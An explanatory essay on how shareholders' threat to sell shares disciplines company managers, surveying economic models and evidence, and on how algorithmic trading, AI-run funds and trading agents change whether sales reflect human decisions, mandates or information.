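# Algorithmic trading, AI-run funds and the shareholder's power to sell

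## Selling shares as a check on management, and the machines that now take part in it

Shareholders own a listed company, one whose shares the public can buy and sell on a stock exchange, but professional managers run it. A shareholder who thinks they run it badly can try to change their conduct or sell. Economists use "exit" to mean selling a company's shares, or declining to hold them, because of how the managers run the company. Exit can act as a check on managers because heavy selling tends to push down the share price, and managers can lose money, and sometimes their jobs, when the price is low.

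This account assumes that a person studied the company, disliked what she saw and sold. Much share trading no longer works that way. Computer programs now place many orders, and in some funds a program also chooses which shares to sell and when. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the European Union's markets regulator, said it included artificial intelligence in its latest guidance on algorithmic trading because firms already use it extensively (ESMA, 2026). Whether selling still conveys anyone's judgment of the managers depends on what the programs do and at what stage of the process they do it.

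### Why the owners do not run the company

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board of directors, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board oversees long-term plans and hires and fires the executives. Shareholders elect the directors and must approve some major transactions, but they have no right to manage the business from day to day. According to Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, every American state has an equivalent rule.

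A disappointed shareholder cannot expect much from a court either. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the business judgment rule as the centrepiece of the state's corporation law. Under this rule, judges leave a decision alone if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and made it carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unwise.

In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the resulting problem as the separation of ownership and control. Managers who own only a small part of a company bear little of the loss when they waste its money. Edmans (2013), in *Blockholders and Corporate Governance*, lists the usual symptoms as too little effort, wasteful investment, and excessive salaries and perks.

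### Leaving and speaking up

The term "exit" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* compared how people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. Some exit, like a customer who takes his business elsewhere. Others complain, vote, petition or argue, which Hirschman called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once.

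Hirschman began from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which the journalist Justin Fox retells in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*. The railways performed badly even though competition from lorries should have pushed them to improve. Hirschman's explanation was that the commercial shippers, who had the most at stake and would have complained the loudest, had already switched to the roads. Their exit removed the managers' likely critics, and the managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways.

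Hirschman saw a similar danger in the stock market. He quoted the Wall Street rule, "if you do not like the management you should sell your stock", and an investment manual's verdict that it perpetuates bad management. The best-informed shareholders are the first to look elsewhere, because other shares are so easy to buy, and the company loses their knowledge when they sell. In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he acknowledged that his original comparison was biased against voice, because he had assumed that speaking up takes time, effort and perhaps money, while leaving generally takes none of these.

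Campaigning against a board costs a shareholder more than selling does. She pays for the whole campaign but collects only her own fraction of the gain, while the other shareholders benefit without paying. A bigger stake helps, which is why the literature pays so much attention to blockholders, investors whose stakes are large enough to make studying the company worthwhile and whose sales can move the price. Researchers usually define a blockholder as someone with at least 5% of the shares, and Edmans cites a count in which 96% of American companies had one. He also cites an estimate that control takes about 20%, and in a sample of the twenty largest American companies, only a fifth had a holder of that size. Few blockholders can therefore give management orders, and an investor with 6% can only try to persuade it or sell her shares.

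*UK Equity Markets and Long-term Decision Making* (Kay, 2012), a review for the British government, concluded that public equity markets encourage shareholders to sell (exit) rather than engage with management (voice), "replacing the concerned investor with the anonymous trader". Kay wanted more engagement and less trading. By contrast, Edmans surveys theories in which traders, anonymous or not, help govern companies.

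### How a sale reaches the managers

A company loses revenue when a customer leaves, but it loses no money when a shareholder sells, because another investor pays for the shares. Most companies also don't need new money from shareholders. Kay found that most listed British companies pay for their projects with cash from their own operations. The managers of a listed company could therefore be as indifferent to exit as the managers of the Nigerian railways, unless a sale hurts them in some other way.

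When a shareholder sells a large stake, the firm on the other side of the trade has to consider that the seller may know something it doesn't, so it protects itself by offering less. The lower price can then hurt the company's managers in two ways.

When shareholders sell and the share price falls, managers can be affected through their pay and through the threat of a takeover. Fox points out that, over the decades before he wrote, companies tied managers' pay more closely to the share price, which made managers more sensitive to shareholders selling. A chief executive who holds 500,000 shares loses £1 million when the price falls by £2. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that a low share price may also attract a bidder who expects to run the business better and to replace its managers. A company with 100 million shares, for example, has a market value of £1 billion at £10 a share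 but only £700 million at £7.

Often nobody needs to sell, because knowing that informed shareholders would leave may be enough to keep managers careful. Economists have built formal models of this threat of exit. Edmans notes that the seller in these models may care only about her own profit and need not consider the managers' behaviour at all. A trading program could therefore exert the same pressure as an indignant investor, provided that it sells when managers do badly and holds on when they do well. Whether it does so depends on the kind of program.

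### From a saver to an order

Suppose a teacher pays £200 a month into a retirement fund, and the fund later sells its two million shares in a supermarket chain. Several choices lie behind the sale. The teacher, or the trustees of her pension scheme, picked the fund. The fund has a mandate, which states its aim and what it may hold. People, computer programs or both chose the supermarket's shares, later decided to sell them, and then turned that decision into orders on an exchange.

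The teacher has no say over the supermarket. Kay observes that the asset manager, the firm that runs the fund, typically holds both of the rights that matter to a company's decisions, the right to vote and the right to buy or sell shares. She can leave the fund, and if enough savers do so, the manager has to sell shares to pay them, whatever it thinks of the companies. Kay adds that clients too often choose and monitor asset managers on short-term performance against rivals, which tempts managers to study other investors instead of the business. So even when people make all the decisions, their trades can reflect little judgment about how the supermarket is run.

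Funds differ most in who or what chooses their shares. In a traditional fund, a human discretionary manager decides share by share what to buy and sell. An index fund holds the shares in a published index, such as the hundred largest companies on an exchange, and sells only when the index changes or its investors withdraw money, so bad management does not by itself lead to a sale. A quantitative fund chooses its holdings with a statistical model that people designed and supervise. The model might give a lower score to companies whose debts grow faster than their earnings. In an AI-run fund, a machine-learning system or a group of agents built on language models chooses which shares to buy and sell and when, with or without a person's approval. These last two types overlap, since quantitative funds also use machine learning. A rough way to classify a fund is to find out whether its staff could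 say beforehand what would make it sell.

The last link, execution, is also automated. If the fund offered two million shares at once, the price would drop before it had sold them all, so its trading desk uses an execution algorithm. This is a program that carries out a decision already made, usually by splitting the trade into many small orders. The buyer of each piece may well be a market maker, a firm that quotes prices to buy and sell and holds shares only briefly. Market makers are now usually automated. They make their money from the gap between their two prices and have no interest in the supermarket's strategy.

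Savers can also invest without a fund by using a trading agent, a language-model program that can place orders in an investor's own account. The agent may follow the investor's instructions exactly, or it may pick the shares, decide when to sell and send the orders, so that one program handles nearly the whole chain.

### Why "algorithmic trading" is too wide a term

Most of this machinery is classed as algorithmic trading, which means trading in which a computer program sets at least the timing, price or size of orders. The legal definition is similar. The *algorithmic trading* entry from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British markets, covers trading in which an algorithm automatically determines such features of an order with limited or no human intervention. Under Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention counts as limited even if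 a machine takes the decisions at only one stage of an order, from starting it to carrying it out. ESMA (2022) confirmed that the definition includes software that slices an order before execution.

The supermarket sale would therefore be algorithmic trading even if a fund manager had spent a year deciding whether to make it. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that the regulator gives market making, arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets) and execution as examples of algorithmic strategies. None of them requires a view on how managers run a company.

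The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) draws a more useful distinction between algorithms that determine what to buy or sell and algorithms that then generate and submit the orders. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), firms' trade reports to regulators separately identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the one responsible for execution. If both a person and an algorithm were involved in execution, the firm determines which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance.

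### Three senses of human judgment

Even a perfect record of who decided to sell would not fully settle whether a sale reflects human judgment, because it can do so in more than one way.

A decision to sell shares is human if a person made it, even if an algorithm executes the order. For example, a fund manager might hear a chief executive dodge questions about debt and sell that afternoon.

A machine's sale of shares falls under a human mandate if a person set the goal and the limits and can overrule the machine. The staff of a quantitative fund might cap every holding at 2%, tell the model to sell companies whose debts outgrow their earnings, and keep the power to switch it off. They did not choose to sell the supermarket on a particular Tuesday, but they chose the policy that led to the sale. The European Commission requires similar controls from investment firms that trade by algorithm.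 A person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm, and the firm must set limits beforehand on the price, value and number of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel unexecuted orders at once, though it cannot take back a completed sale. The rules on authorisation and testing apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution, so a program that picks the shares and leaves the trading to a person is exempt. That exemption is sensible for preventing disorderly markets, but it leaves out the program that matters most to anyone who wants to know who is judging the managers.

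Finally, a sale rests on human information if it depends on facts that people found out. For example, a reporter discovers that the supermarket has been paying its suppliers late, and a program reads the article and sells within a second. The reporter's discovery moves the price even though no person chooses to sell.

These senses come apart easily, as some invented cases show.

| The sale | Human decision | Human mandate | Human information |
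|---|---|---|---|
| A discretionary manager sells after visiting the company's shops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A quantitative fund's model sells because analysts cut their profit forecasts | No | Yes | Yes |
| An index fund sells because the company has dropped out of the index | No | Yes | Only at second hand, through the price that shrank the company |
| An AI-run fund infers weak trade from satellite images of car parks, and an employee approves the sale in seconds | In form | Yes | No |
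| A trading agent sells after reading a newspaper investigation; its owner told it to make money and never looked again | No | Barely | Yes |

The employee in the fourth case made a choice, and a trade report might well carry his name, but he added nothing to the machine's analysis. In the last case, the owner exercised no judgment about the company, but the journalists behind the investigation exercised a good deal. Whether people still judge managers by selling therefore depends on which of the three senses matters for the purpose at hand. A supervisor looking for someone to hold responsible will care most about the mandate, while a chief executive wondering whether the market has noticed her mistakes has more reason to care about the information.

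### The order of the tests

The tests are ordered because failing an early one can make the later ones unnecessary. The first is whether the threat of selling disciplines managers at all. If it never did, little is lost when a machine does the selling. The second is how much of the trading machines do. The next is who decides to sell, both inside funds and in the accounts of individuals who use trading agents, which trading volume cannot show. After that, the question is whether share prices still reflect new information about companies, and whether managers and boards still respond to them. Takeovers need a separate test because a low price only encourages a bid, and somebody still has to make one and accept it. The last test is what owners could still do if AI ran both the funds and the companies. That case is part of the wider worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly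 lose influence over institutions as machines take over the work inside them.

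## How the threat of selling disciplines a manager

A shareholder's threat to sell can discipline a manager even though selling won't recover money she has already wasted. In the model in *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009), a blockholder who spots bad management sells because waiting would cost him more. The harm to the manager is a side effect, so the threat doesn't depend on his wanting to punish her.

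### Selling before the news gets out

Dasgupta and Piacentino (2011), in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, restate the model over three dates. At the first, a manager can do something that benefits her but damages the company, such as overpaying for a rival because she wants to run a bigger business. She knows how much damage it would do. A blockholder sees what she has done and can sell at the second date, and at the third everybody finds out. Her pay depends on the share price at both later dates.

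Without the blockholder, nobody who trades at the second date knows what the manager did, so the price cannot reflect it until the end. If B is her private benefit, D is the damage to the company, and w₂ is the amount her pay falls when the final price falls by a dollar, she goes ahead whenever D is no more than B/w₂.

When the blockholder offers his shares at the second date, the market maker cannot tell whether he has seen bad management or simply needs cash. It lowers the price by an amount S that allows for both possibilities, so S is less than the average damage a guilty manager does. A blockholder who knows the manager is guilty therefore does better to sell at that price than to wait for the full loss. If blockholders never needed cash, the market maker would treat every sale as proof of bad management, and the blockholder would gain nothing by selling early.

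Because the manager foresees this, she now goes ahead only if the damage is no more than (B − w₁(1 − θ)S)/w₂, where w₁ is the amount her pay falls with each dollar off the price at the second date and θ is the chance that the blockholder will need cash. The subtracted term is the threat of exit. It contains 1 − θ because a well-behaved manager also suffers the markdown when her blockholder needs cash, so only the extra risk from behaving badly can deter her. Some less damaging misconduct remains in the model. If the threat stopped all of it, the market maker would know that every sale was made to raise cash and would pay the full price, which would remove the threat.

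Suppose, in an example much simpler than the model, that bad management costs the company $100 million and gives the manager a private gain worth $0.3 million. The board sets her pay before the full loss is known, and her pay changes by 1% of any change in the company's value that the share price reflects. If the price reflected the full loss by then, she would lose $1 million. She breaks even when the company's market value falls by $30 million, so the threat of selling deters her only if more than 30% of the loss reaches the price before the board sets her pay.

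Suppose a manager's pay moves by 1% of any change in her company's market value, and managing it badly would gain her $0.3 million but destroy $100 million of the company's value. If the share price reflects 50% of that loss, market value falls by $50 million and her pay by $0.5 million, leaving her $0.2 million worse off. If the price reflects only 20% of the loss, her pay falls by $0.2 million and she comes out $0.1 million ahead. The price can therefore miss half the loss and still deter her. Her contract matters as much as the market does, though. If her pay moved by only 0.2% of the change in value, even a price that reflected the entire loss would cost her just $0.2 million, and no amount of informed selling would deter her.

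The threat works less well when owners want the manager to do something she would rather avoid, such as closing a factory she is fond of. Every investor can see whether she has closed it, but only the blockholder knows how much money the closure saves. According to Edmans, in this version of Admati and Pfleiderer's model the blockholder sells if the saving is small. His sale lowers the share price even though she did what the owners wanted. A manager who expects a small saving would get a higher share price for closing the factory if no investor knew the size of the saving, so the blockholder's presence can make her less willing to close it. Dasgupta and Piacentino acknowledge that they built on the version of the model in which the threat of selling works best.

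### Room to invest for the long term

Managers can also fail their shareholders by neglecting investments that take years to pay off. Edmans addressed this problem in a separate 2009 model. His later survey lists reasons a manager may care more about today's share price than the company's eventual value. She may fear a takeover or dismissal, worry about her reputation, or plan to sell her own shares soon.

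Suppose a drug company doubles its spending on research and its profit falls this year. Outsiders cannot tell whether it is investing or failing. If they assume the worst and the share price drops, the manager has a reason to cut the research. A blockholder who has studied the laboratories can tell the difference, and sells only if the business is failing. If he stays, other investors can take that as a sign that the company is investing, so the price falls less. The threat of exit therefore punishes poor managers and also protects good ones when long-term investment lowers current profit.

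Anyone could study the laboratories, but Edmans explains why a blockholder has more reason to than a trader who owns no shares. That trader can profit from bad news only by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Where short selling is costly or restricted, bad news is worth little to him. A blockholder can sell shares he already owns, and the more he owns, the more the research is worth to him. But an investor with a very large stake cannot sell it all without sharply lowering the price, so the best stake for this purpose is medium-sized. The argument depends on the cost of research, so a program that studied companies cheaply might make it worthwhile to watch smaller holdings.

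Liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade many shares without moving the price much, is also important in the model. In a liquid market, the blockholder sells more when he learns something bad. Because he can profit more from information, he gathers more of it and is willing to buy a larger initial stake. But each share he sells moves the price less, because his order is harder to distinguish from everyone else's. Edmans finds that the benefits outweigh this drawback, so the price reflects the company's value more closely in a liquid market.

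### Several blockholders competing

If a single informed blockholder sold everything at once, the price would drop before he finished, so he sells less. This benefits him, but it keeps part of what he knows out of the price and so weakens the pressure on the manager. In *Governance Through Trading and Intervention*, Edmans and Manso (2011) asked what happens when several blockholders know the same thing.

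When several blockholders have the same information, they compete to trade on it. Each would like the others to sell slowly, but none can make them, so together they trade more than a single investor would. Edmans and Manso measure price informativeness as the expected change in the price for each dollar of change in the company's value. With I informed blockholders, it equals I/(I + 1). On average, the price reflects half of the change with one blockholder, two thirds with two, and four fifths with four. The first blockholder already knew everything the others know, so the increase comes from competition alone. Competition also lowers their combined trading profits, and under the formula for those profits, four blockholders together earn a fifth less than one would alone.

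In the $100 million example, the manager's pay moves by 1% of the change in value, and blockholders must reveal 30% of the loss to deter her. A single blockholder, who reveals half of it, is enough. If the manager's pay moved by only 0.5% of the change, the threshold would be 60%, and it would take two blockholders to reach it.

The manager in this model chooses an effort level of φαI/(I + 1) − 1, where φ is how much her effort adds to the company's value and α is the fraction of the company she owns. Because the formula multiplies price informativeness by her ownership, a manager with almost no shares has little reason to work harder, however informative the price is.

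Having more blockholders can reduce a company's value, because splitting a large stake weakens voice. Each owner of a smaller stake gains less from a campaign against the board. In the basic model, the number of blockholders that maximises the company's value is the ratio of the productivity of the manager's effort to that of the blockholders' own intervention, minus one. If the manager's effort is five times as productive as theirs, the best number is four. The basic model also assumes that blockholders get their information free. When Edmans and Manso make them pay for it, competition can reduce trading profits so much that some blockholders don't buy the information and have nothing to trade on. Companies with several blockholders are common. Among 1,240 American companies in 2001, 70% had at least two shareholders who each held 5% or more of the shares, and 26% had at least four.

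### Funds that would rather not sell

The blockholders in these models invest their own money, but Dasgupta and Piacentino point out that institutions investing for other people hold over 70% of publicly traded American shares. Such a fund may keep its shares even when it sees that the company is badly run and knows that the price will fall.

A fund may keep its shares in a badly managed company because selling them could drive away its clients. Clients want a fund that picks good companies, and they judge it partly by its trades. In Dasgupta and Piacentino's model, a skilled fund chooses companies whose managers behave well, so it seldom has to sell early. When a fund does sell early, its clients conclude that it chose badly and take their money elsewhere. If it keeps the shares, its clients will eventually find out about the mistake, but it collects fees until then.

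Whether the threat of selling works depends on how the fund is paid. The fund receives a fixed fee for each period it keeps a client, plus a share of the value of the investments. If the fixed fee matters enough, and clients care enough about finding a skilled fund, there is no equilibrium in which the fund sells when, and only when, the manager misbehaves. In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does, but here the fund would do better by keeping its shares. Managers can foresee this, so the threat doesn't discipline them.

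American mutual funds, which pool the public's savings, fit this description. A 1970 law bars them from taking a bonus for good results unless they accept a matching penalty for bad ones, and nearly all simply charge a percentage of the money they manage. Hedge funds, which are private funds under looser rules, usually take a substantial share of their profits. In the model, a fund that cares enough about profits does sell. The evidence that Dasgupta and Piacentino cite fits their argument only loosely. Between 1982 and 1993, bank trusts used exit more than investment companies did, though the trusts probably had less to fear from clients leaving.

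Replacing the fund manager with a program would not by itself solve this problem. A program has no career to protect, but the firm that runs it would still depend on fees and could set goals that make the program just as reluctant to sell.

Funds that would not sell on their own could still strengthen the threat of selling, provided that a better-informed shareholder sells first. Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis (2021), in *The Wall Street Stampede*, model companies with several institutional blockholders and find that mutual funds react strongly when an informed blockholder leaves. The funds sell too, which makes the blockholder's exit more damaging to the manager.

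Funds can also have a reason to prop up a price. Edmans describes a model by Goldman and Strobl in which a blockholder expects it may have to sell before the company's true value becomes known. It may then keep its shares, or even buy more, to get a better price later. This works only when outsiders find the company hard to value, so the manager, who also likes a high price, chooses investments that are too complicated.

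### Looking for a threat in the data

When a threat to sell works, the shareholder doesn't sell, so researchers cannot measure the threat's effect by counting sales. In *Exit as Governance*, Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar (2013) instead studied liquidity, which is how easily shares can be sold. If blockholders discipline managers by threatening to sell, companies with large blockholders should become more valuable when selling gets easier and less valuable when it gets harder.

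The researchers looked for events that changed liquidity for reasons unconnected with any single company. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the Russian debt default of 1998 began abroad but made American shares harder to trade. In early 2001, American exchanges switched from quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar to quoting them in cents, a change known as decimalization. The smaller price steps made trading easier.

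They measured a company's value by Q, which compares what investors will pay for the company with the value of its assets, and compared companies by how much of their stock blockholders owned. The table shows the change in Q associated with an increase of one standard deviation in block ownership, roughly the gap between an average company and one clearly above average.

| Event | Liquidity | Change in Q |
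|---|---|---|
| Asian financial crisis | Fell | −3.5% |
| Russian default | Fell | −4.7% |
| Decimalization | Rose | +7.1% |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Fell | −2.5% |

The effect runs in the direction the theory predicts each time. Bharath and colleagues also checked whether they had merely picked up an existing trend. They repeated the test on periods of equal length just before the Asian, Russian and decimalization events, when there was no such shock, and found nothing similar. They put less weight on the 2008 crisis because it also damaged companies' ordinary business.

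Liquidity might also help blockholders through voice. An investor who plans a campaign against the board gains more from it if she can first buy extra shares cheaply, and a liquid market lets her do so. This could also explain the pattern in the table. To separate the two explanations, Bharath and colleagues looked at how heavily managers' wealth depended on the share price. Selling hurts managers by lowering that price, so the threat should work best on those with the most wealth tied to it, while theories of voice give this no direct role. The effect was far more pronounced in companies with such managers.

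The size of managers' own blocks did not explain the result, although the votes that come with a large block might help a manager resist a campaign. The pattern also held where managers were well protected from shareholder campaigns. It was stronger in companies with a lot of spare cash, where managers have more opportunity to waste money. This fits Admati and Pfleiderer's finding that exit is better at stopping bad actions than at encouraging good ones.

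These checks make the threat of exit a likely explanation, but the study can't show that the threat changed any manager's mind. It measures what investors paid for companies and has no data on whether managers dropped foolish acquisitions because a blockholder might leave. Blockholders also weren't assigned to companies at random. Edmans warns that in this kind of test, block ownership may be a proxy for some other feature that makes a company more sensitive to liquidity. The earlier crises may have affected the value of American companies directly, although this objection applies less to decimalization. All four events took place between 1997 and 2008, so they can't show whether blockholders that leave their decisions to programs exert the same pressure.

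*Blockholder Exit Threats and Financial Reporting Quality*, an accounting study, gives more direct evidence of what managers do. It finds better financial reporting in companies where the threat of exit is stronger, and a larger effect where the manager's wealth depends more on the share price. Managers control financial reporting, though it is only one part of running a company.

Back, Li and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Liquidity and Governance*, find that liquidity makes a large investor more likely to sell her block than to intervene, and they conclude from several changes in liquidity that it harms governance on average. Their tests, however, measure how active blockholders are. On that measure, governance gets worse when a blockholder stops writing letters to the board because selling has become easy, even if the manager now fears the blockholder's exit more. Some sales really are a loss,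 such as what Edmans calls cutting and running, when an investor who could have fixed a problem sells instead, while the price still reflects the hope that she will step in.

Exit and voice can also support each other. Dasgupta and Piacentino identify companies whose managers heed a blockholder's proposals only when they believe he would sell if ignored. So the findings of Back and colleagues do not refute those of Bharath and colleagues, but they do mean that easier selling can reduce the supervision shareholders had before.

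### When a sale counts

The threat of exit works only if the shareholder knows something about the company's performance that the market does not. The shareholder also has to sell because of what the managers did, and the sale has to move the share price before their pay is set. Finally, the managers have to care about that price. If any one of these conditions fails completely, the others cannot make up for it. For example, a fund's analyst may understand a company perfectly, but the managers have no reason to fear a sale if the fund refuses to sell because it might lose clients.

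None of the conditions requires a human seller. If a program sells when a company's debts grow faster than its earnings, and reckless managers let that happen, its sales depend on their conduct even though it contains no definition of good management. A manager may find it hard to tell what would make a machine-learning system sell, but she can still learn to expect a lower share price when she runs the company badly, and in these models that expectation is enough to discipline her.

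It is harder to tell from trading records whether a seller was reacting to what the managers did. In the $100 million example, suppose that a sale by the blockholder takes $50 million off the company's market value, and that he always sells if the manager misbehaves but also has a one-in-five chance of having to sell for some unrelated reason. The average fall is then $10 million if the manager behaves well and $50 million if she misbehaves. The $40 million difference costs her $0.4 million in pay, which still exceeds her private gain of $0.3 million. If the chance of an unrelated sale rises to one in two, the difference shrinks to $25 million, or $0.25 million in pay, and she misbehaves. These figures overstate the threat, because a market maker that knew how often the blockholder sold for unrelated reasons would take less than $50 million off the price.

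If the blockholder would have sold whatever the manager did, the sale gives her no reason to run the company better. This is the case when an index fund sells because its clients withdraw their money. It is also the case when a program sells every share whose price has become too volatile for its limits, and the volatility comes from a war or a change in interest rates. Such a sale may well lower the price and cost the manager her bonus, but she would have lost the bonus however she ran the company.

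## Measuring how much share trading machines do

Writers on the stock market often claim that 60%, 70% or even 80% of share trading is algorithmic. A trading total doesn't show who decided to trade, so these figures don't establish that programs now take most decisions to sell, or that the threat of exit has mostly passed to them. The total may cover the orders that programs carry out, or only the trades in which an automated market maker takes one side. Some writers also point to the shares that index funds and other rule-following funds hold. The number of decisions to sell that machines take matters most for exit, and none of these figures measures it.

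### One sale, several percentages

Suppose a pension fund manager loses faith in a company's executives and decides to sell the fund's entire stake of 1,000,000 shares. Her trading desk passes the order to an execution algorithm. Automated market makers buy 600,000 shares and resell them within minutes to investors who want to keep them. Other investors buy the remaining 400,000 directly from the fund.

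| Trade | Shares | Market maker on one side? |
|---|---|---|
| Fund sells to market makers | 600,000 | Yes |
| Fund sells directly to final buyers | 400,000 | No |
| Market makers resell to final buyers | 600,000 | Yes |
| Total volume | 1,600,000 | 1,200,000 shares, or 75% |

The fund sold 1,000,000 shares, but trading volume was 1,600,000 because 600,000 of them changed hands twice. A market maker was on one side of 75% of that volume. A person alone decided that the fund should exit, but programs executed every trade, so the volume is 100% algorithmic.

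Even the 75% depends on how trades are counted. If we count both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade, participants bought or sold 3,200,000 shares in total. Market makers bought 600,000 and sold 600,000, which is 37.5% of that total. A researcher could honestly publish either figure. The 75% would also rise if the shares passed through more market makers. If the market makers had first sold the 600,000 shares to other market makers, volume would have reached 2,200,000, with a market maker involved in 82% of it, although the fund would still have sold one million shares.

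These percentages would be the same if a statistical model had decided to sell the same shares on the same day and the manager had merely let it. An official count can also miss a machine's decision. ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020) explains that, under European Union rules, an algorithm that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not make the trade algorithmic, provided that no algorithm executes it. If a program picked the sale and an employee typed in the order by hand, the fund's side of the trade would count as non-algorithmic.

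### Where the 60% to 80% figures come from

Many of the older estimates refer to high-frequency trading, a fast kind of algorithmic trading in which computers complete trades within thousandths or millionths of a second. Market makers do much of it. The *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2014), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, traces the estimate that high-frequency trading exceeds half of total volume to the SEC's own Concept Release, a discussion paper. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) cites other people's estimates of roughly 55% for American shares and about 40% for European ones, and warns that the term has no universal or legal definition.

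Four years later the SEC's staff avoided the problem by calling the use of algorithms in trading "pervasive", a word that covers the pension fund's order as well as a market maker's. The passage comes from the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), as reprinted in Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*.

In *The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine*, an essay on financial bubbles, Sornette and Cauwels (2012) write that machines do up to 80% of trading in American shares "without any human intervention or decision", and that high-frequency trading makes up more than half of total volume. They name no source for the 80%. The figure is plausible as an estimate of how much trading machines execute. If high-frequency firms did a little over half of all trading, and institutions sent much of the rest through execution algorithms, the total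 could approach 80%.

The claim doesn't follow if it is about decisions. The essay's reasoning implies that the pension fund's sale involved no human decision, even though it happened only because of a person's judgment of the executives.

Sornette and Cauwels give another 80% figure, which readers could easily confuse with this one. Using their own statistical model, they estimate that earlier trades, rather than new information from outside the market, now trigger at least 80% of transactions, up from 30% in the 1990s. They attribute the increase to machines, but the measure doesn't distinguish between machines and people, so it would also rise if frightened investors sold because others were selling.

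Europe has a better-documented figure. ESMA collected data from 52 trading venues in 24 countries for 2018 and 2019 and found that high-frequency trading made up around 60% of trading in shares. Other algorithmic trading came on top of that. Under the European definition, a high-frequency trader needs fast connections to the market and a system that handles individual orders without human intervention. It must also send an average of at least two messages (orders, quotes or cancellations) a second in a single instrument, such as a share, or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Hardly any investor who studies a company before selling its shares would trade like this, so the European 60% consists mostly of trades made without any view of how managers run the company.

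### What the percentage is a percentage of

High-frequency trading's share of orders can be almost three times its share of the value traded. ESMA's *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014) studied 100 shares from nine countries in May 2013. According to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*, high-frequency trading accounted for around 60% of orders in ESMA's sample but 22% of the value traded. A market maker has to withdraw and replace its quotes whenever the price moves, so it sends many orders for every one that leads to a trade. Sornette and Cauwels cite an analysis by the data company Nanex in which 99% of quotes disappeared within a second without a trade.

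Researchers also disagree about which firms or orders count as high-frequency. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note on the 2013 data, gives high-frequency trading 24% to 43% of value traded, depending on the method. The 60% figure for 2018 and 2019 comes from a later survey that used a new legal definition and a much larger group of venues. Some of the difference may be growth in high-frequency trading, but these figures cannot show how much.

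ESMA's survey of 2018 and 2019 covered only organised venues, so it left out trading away from exchanges. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* summarises a later ESMA analysis, which found that 75% to 80% of European share trading takes place on order books, the public or semi-public lists in which venues match buyers with sellers. If high-frequency traders did 60% of order-book trading and none elsewhere, their share of all trading would be 45% to 48%. The gap could be wider in the United States. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026) reports that 50.1% of the 17.42 billion shares traded there each day in July 2026 changed hands off exchanges, so a statistic that covers only exchanges leaves out half of that market.

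American equity volume also includes trading that moves no company's shares. SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), from the trade association for American brokers and banks, includes exchange-traded funds (ETFs) in its totals. These are funds whose shares trade on an exchange, and most track an index. When one investor sells an ETF share to another, the shareholder lists of the companies in the fund do not change. In February 2026, ETFs made up 28.7% of equity volume, or 5.7 billion of 20.0 billion shares a day. Average daily volume rose by 28% in a year, but without ETFs the increase works out at about 11%.

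### Institutions and their execution algorithms

The market-wide figures mix pension funds with market makers. Surveys of trading desks focus more closely on the investors whose exit might worry a manager. Between January and June 2025, the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed 253 people in North America who trade shares for institutional investors for its *U.S. equity market trends 2025*. They sent nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms. Of their desks, 36% had also installed an "algo wheel", software that automatically divides orders among different brokers' algorithms.

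Forty per cent is well below the figures for the whole market, mainly because the survey leaves out the firms that trade most often. It may also understate the share of execution done by machines, because the rest includes high-touch trading, in which the fund gives its order to a broker's staff, who may well use an algorithm themselves. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) adds that investors still regard high-touch trading as vital when markets are volatile. Large sales by worried shareholders are likely to cluster in those periods, so the average for the year may be a poor guide to how those sales are carried out.

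*The 2026 Algorithmic Trading Survey* (2026), from The TRADE, a magazine for trading desks, covered long-only managers, who buy shares but don't bet on falling prices. In it, 57% of respondents said they used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded, up from 47% two years earlier, and about a third said they used them for 80% or more. These are percentages of respondents, so they can't be compared directly with the 40%, which is a percentage of trading. Also, 78% of respondents were from Europe, including the United Kingdom, and people who answer a survey on algorithms probably use them more than average.

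The most popular algorithm in the survey, which 82% of these managers use, spreads an order over a period to get close to the market's average price for that period. Another common type searches private venues for buyers without revealing the order to the wider market. A third keeps the fund's trading to a set percentage of the market's volume as that volume changes. A fund could use these algorithms for every trade and still have a person choose each company.

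### Individuals and the firms that fill their orders

SIFMA cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that individual (retail) investors accounted for 21% of American equity volume in 2025, about twice their historical share. SIFMA's *Market Structure Survey* (2021) put their share at 25% to 30% at the height of that year's enthusiasm for trading. Both figures are estimates, because exchanges can identify the broker that sends an order more easily than the customer behind it. Cboe publishes a retail share of 23.0% for July 2026, but only for EDGX, one of its exchanges.

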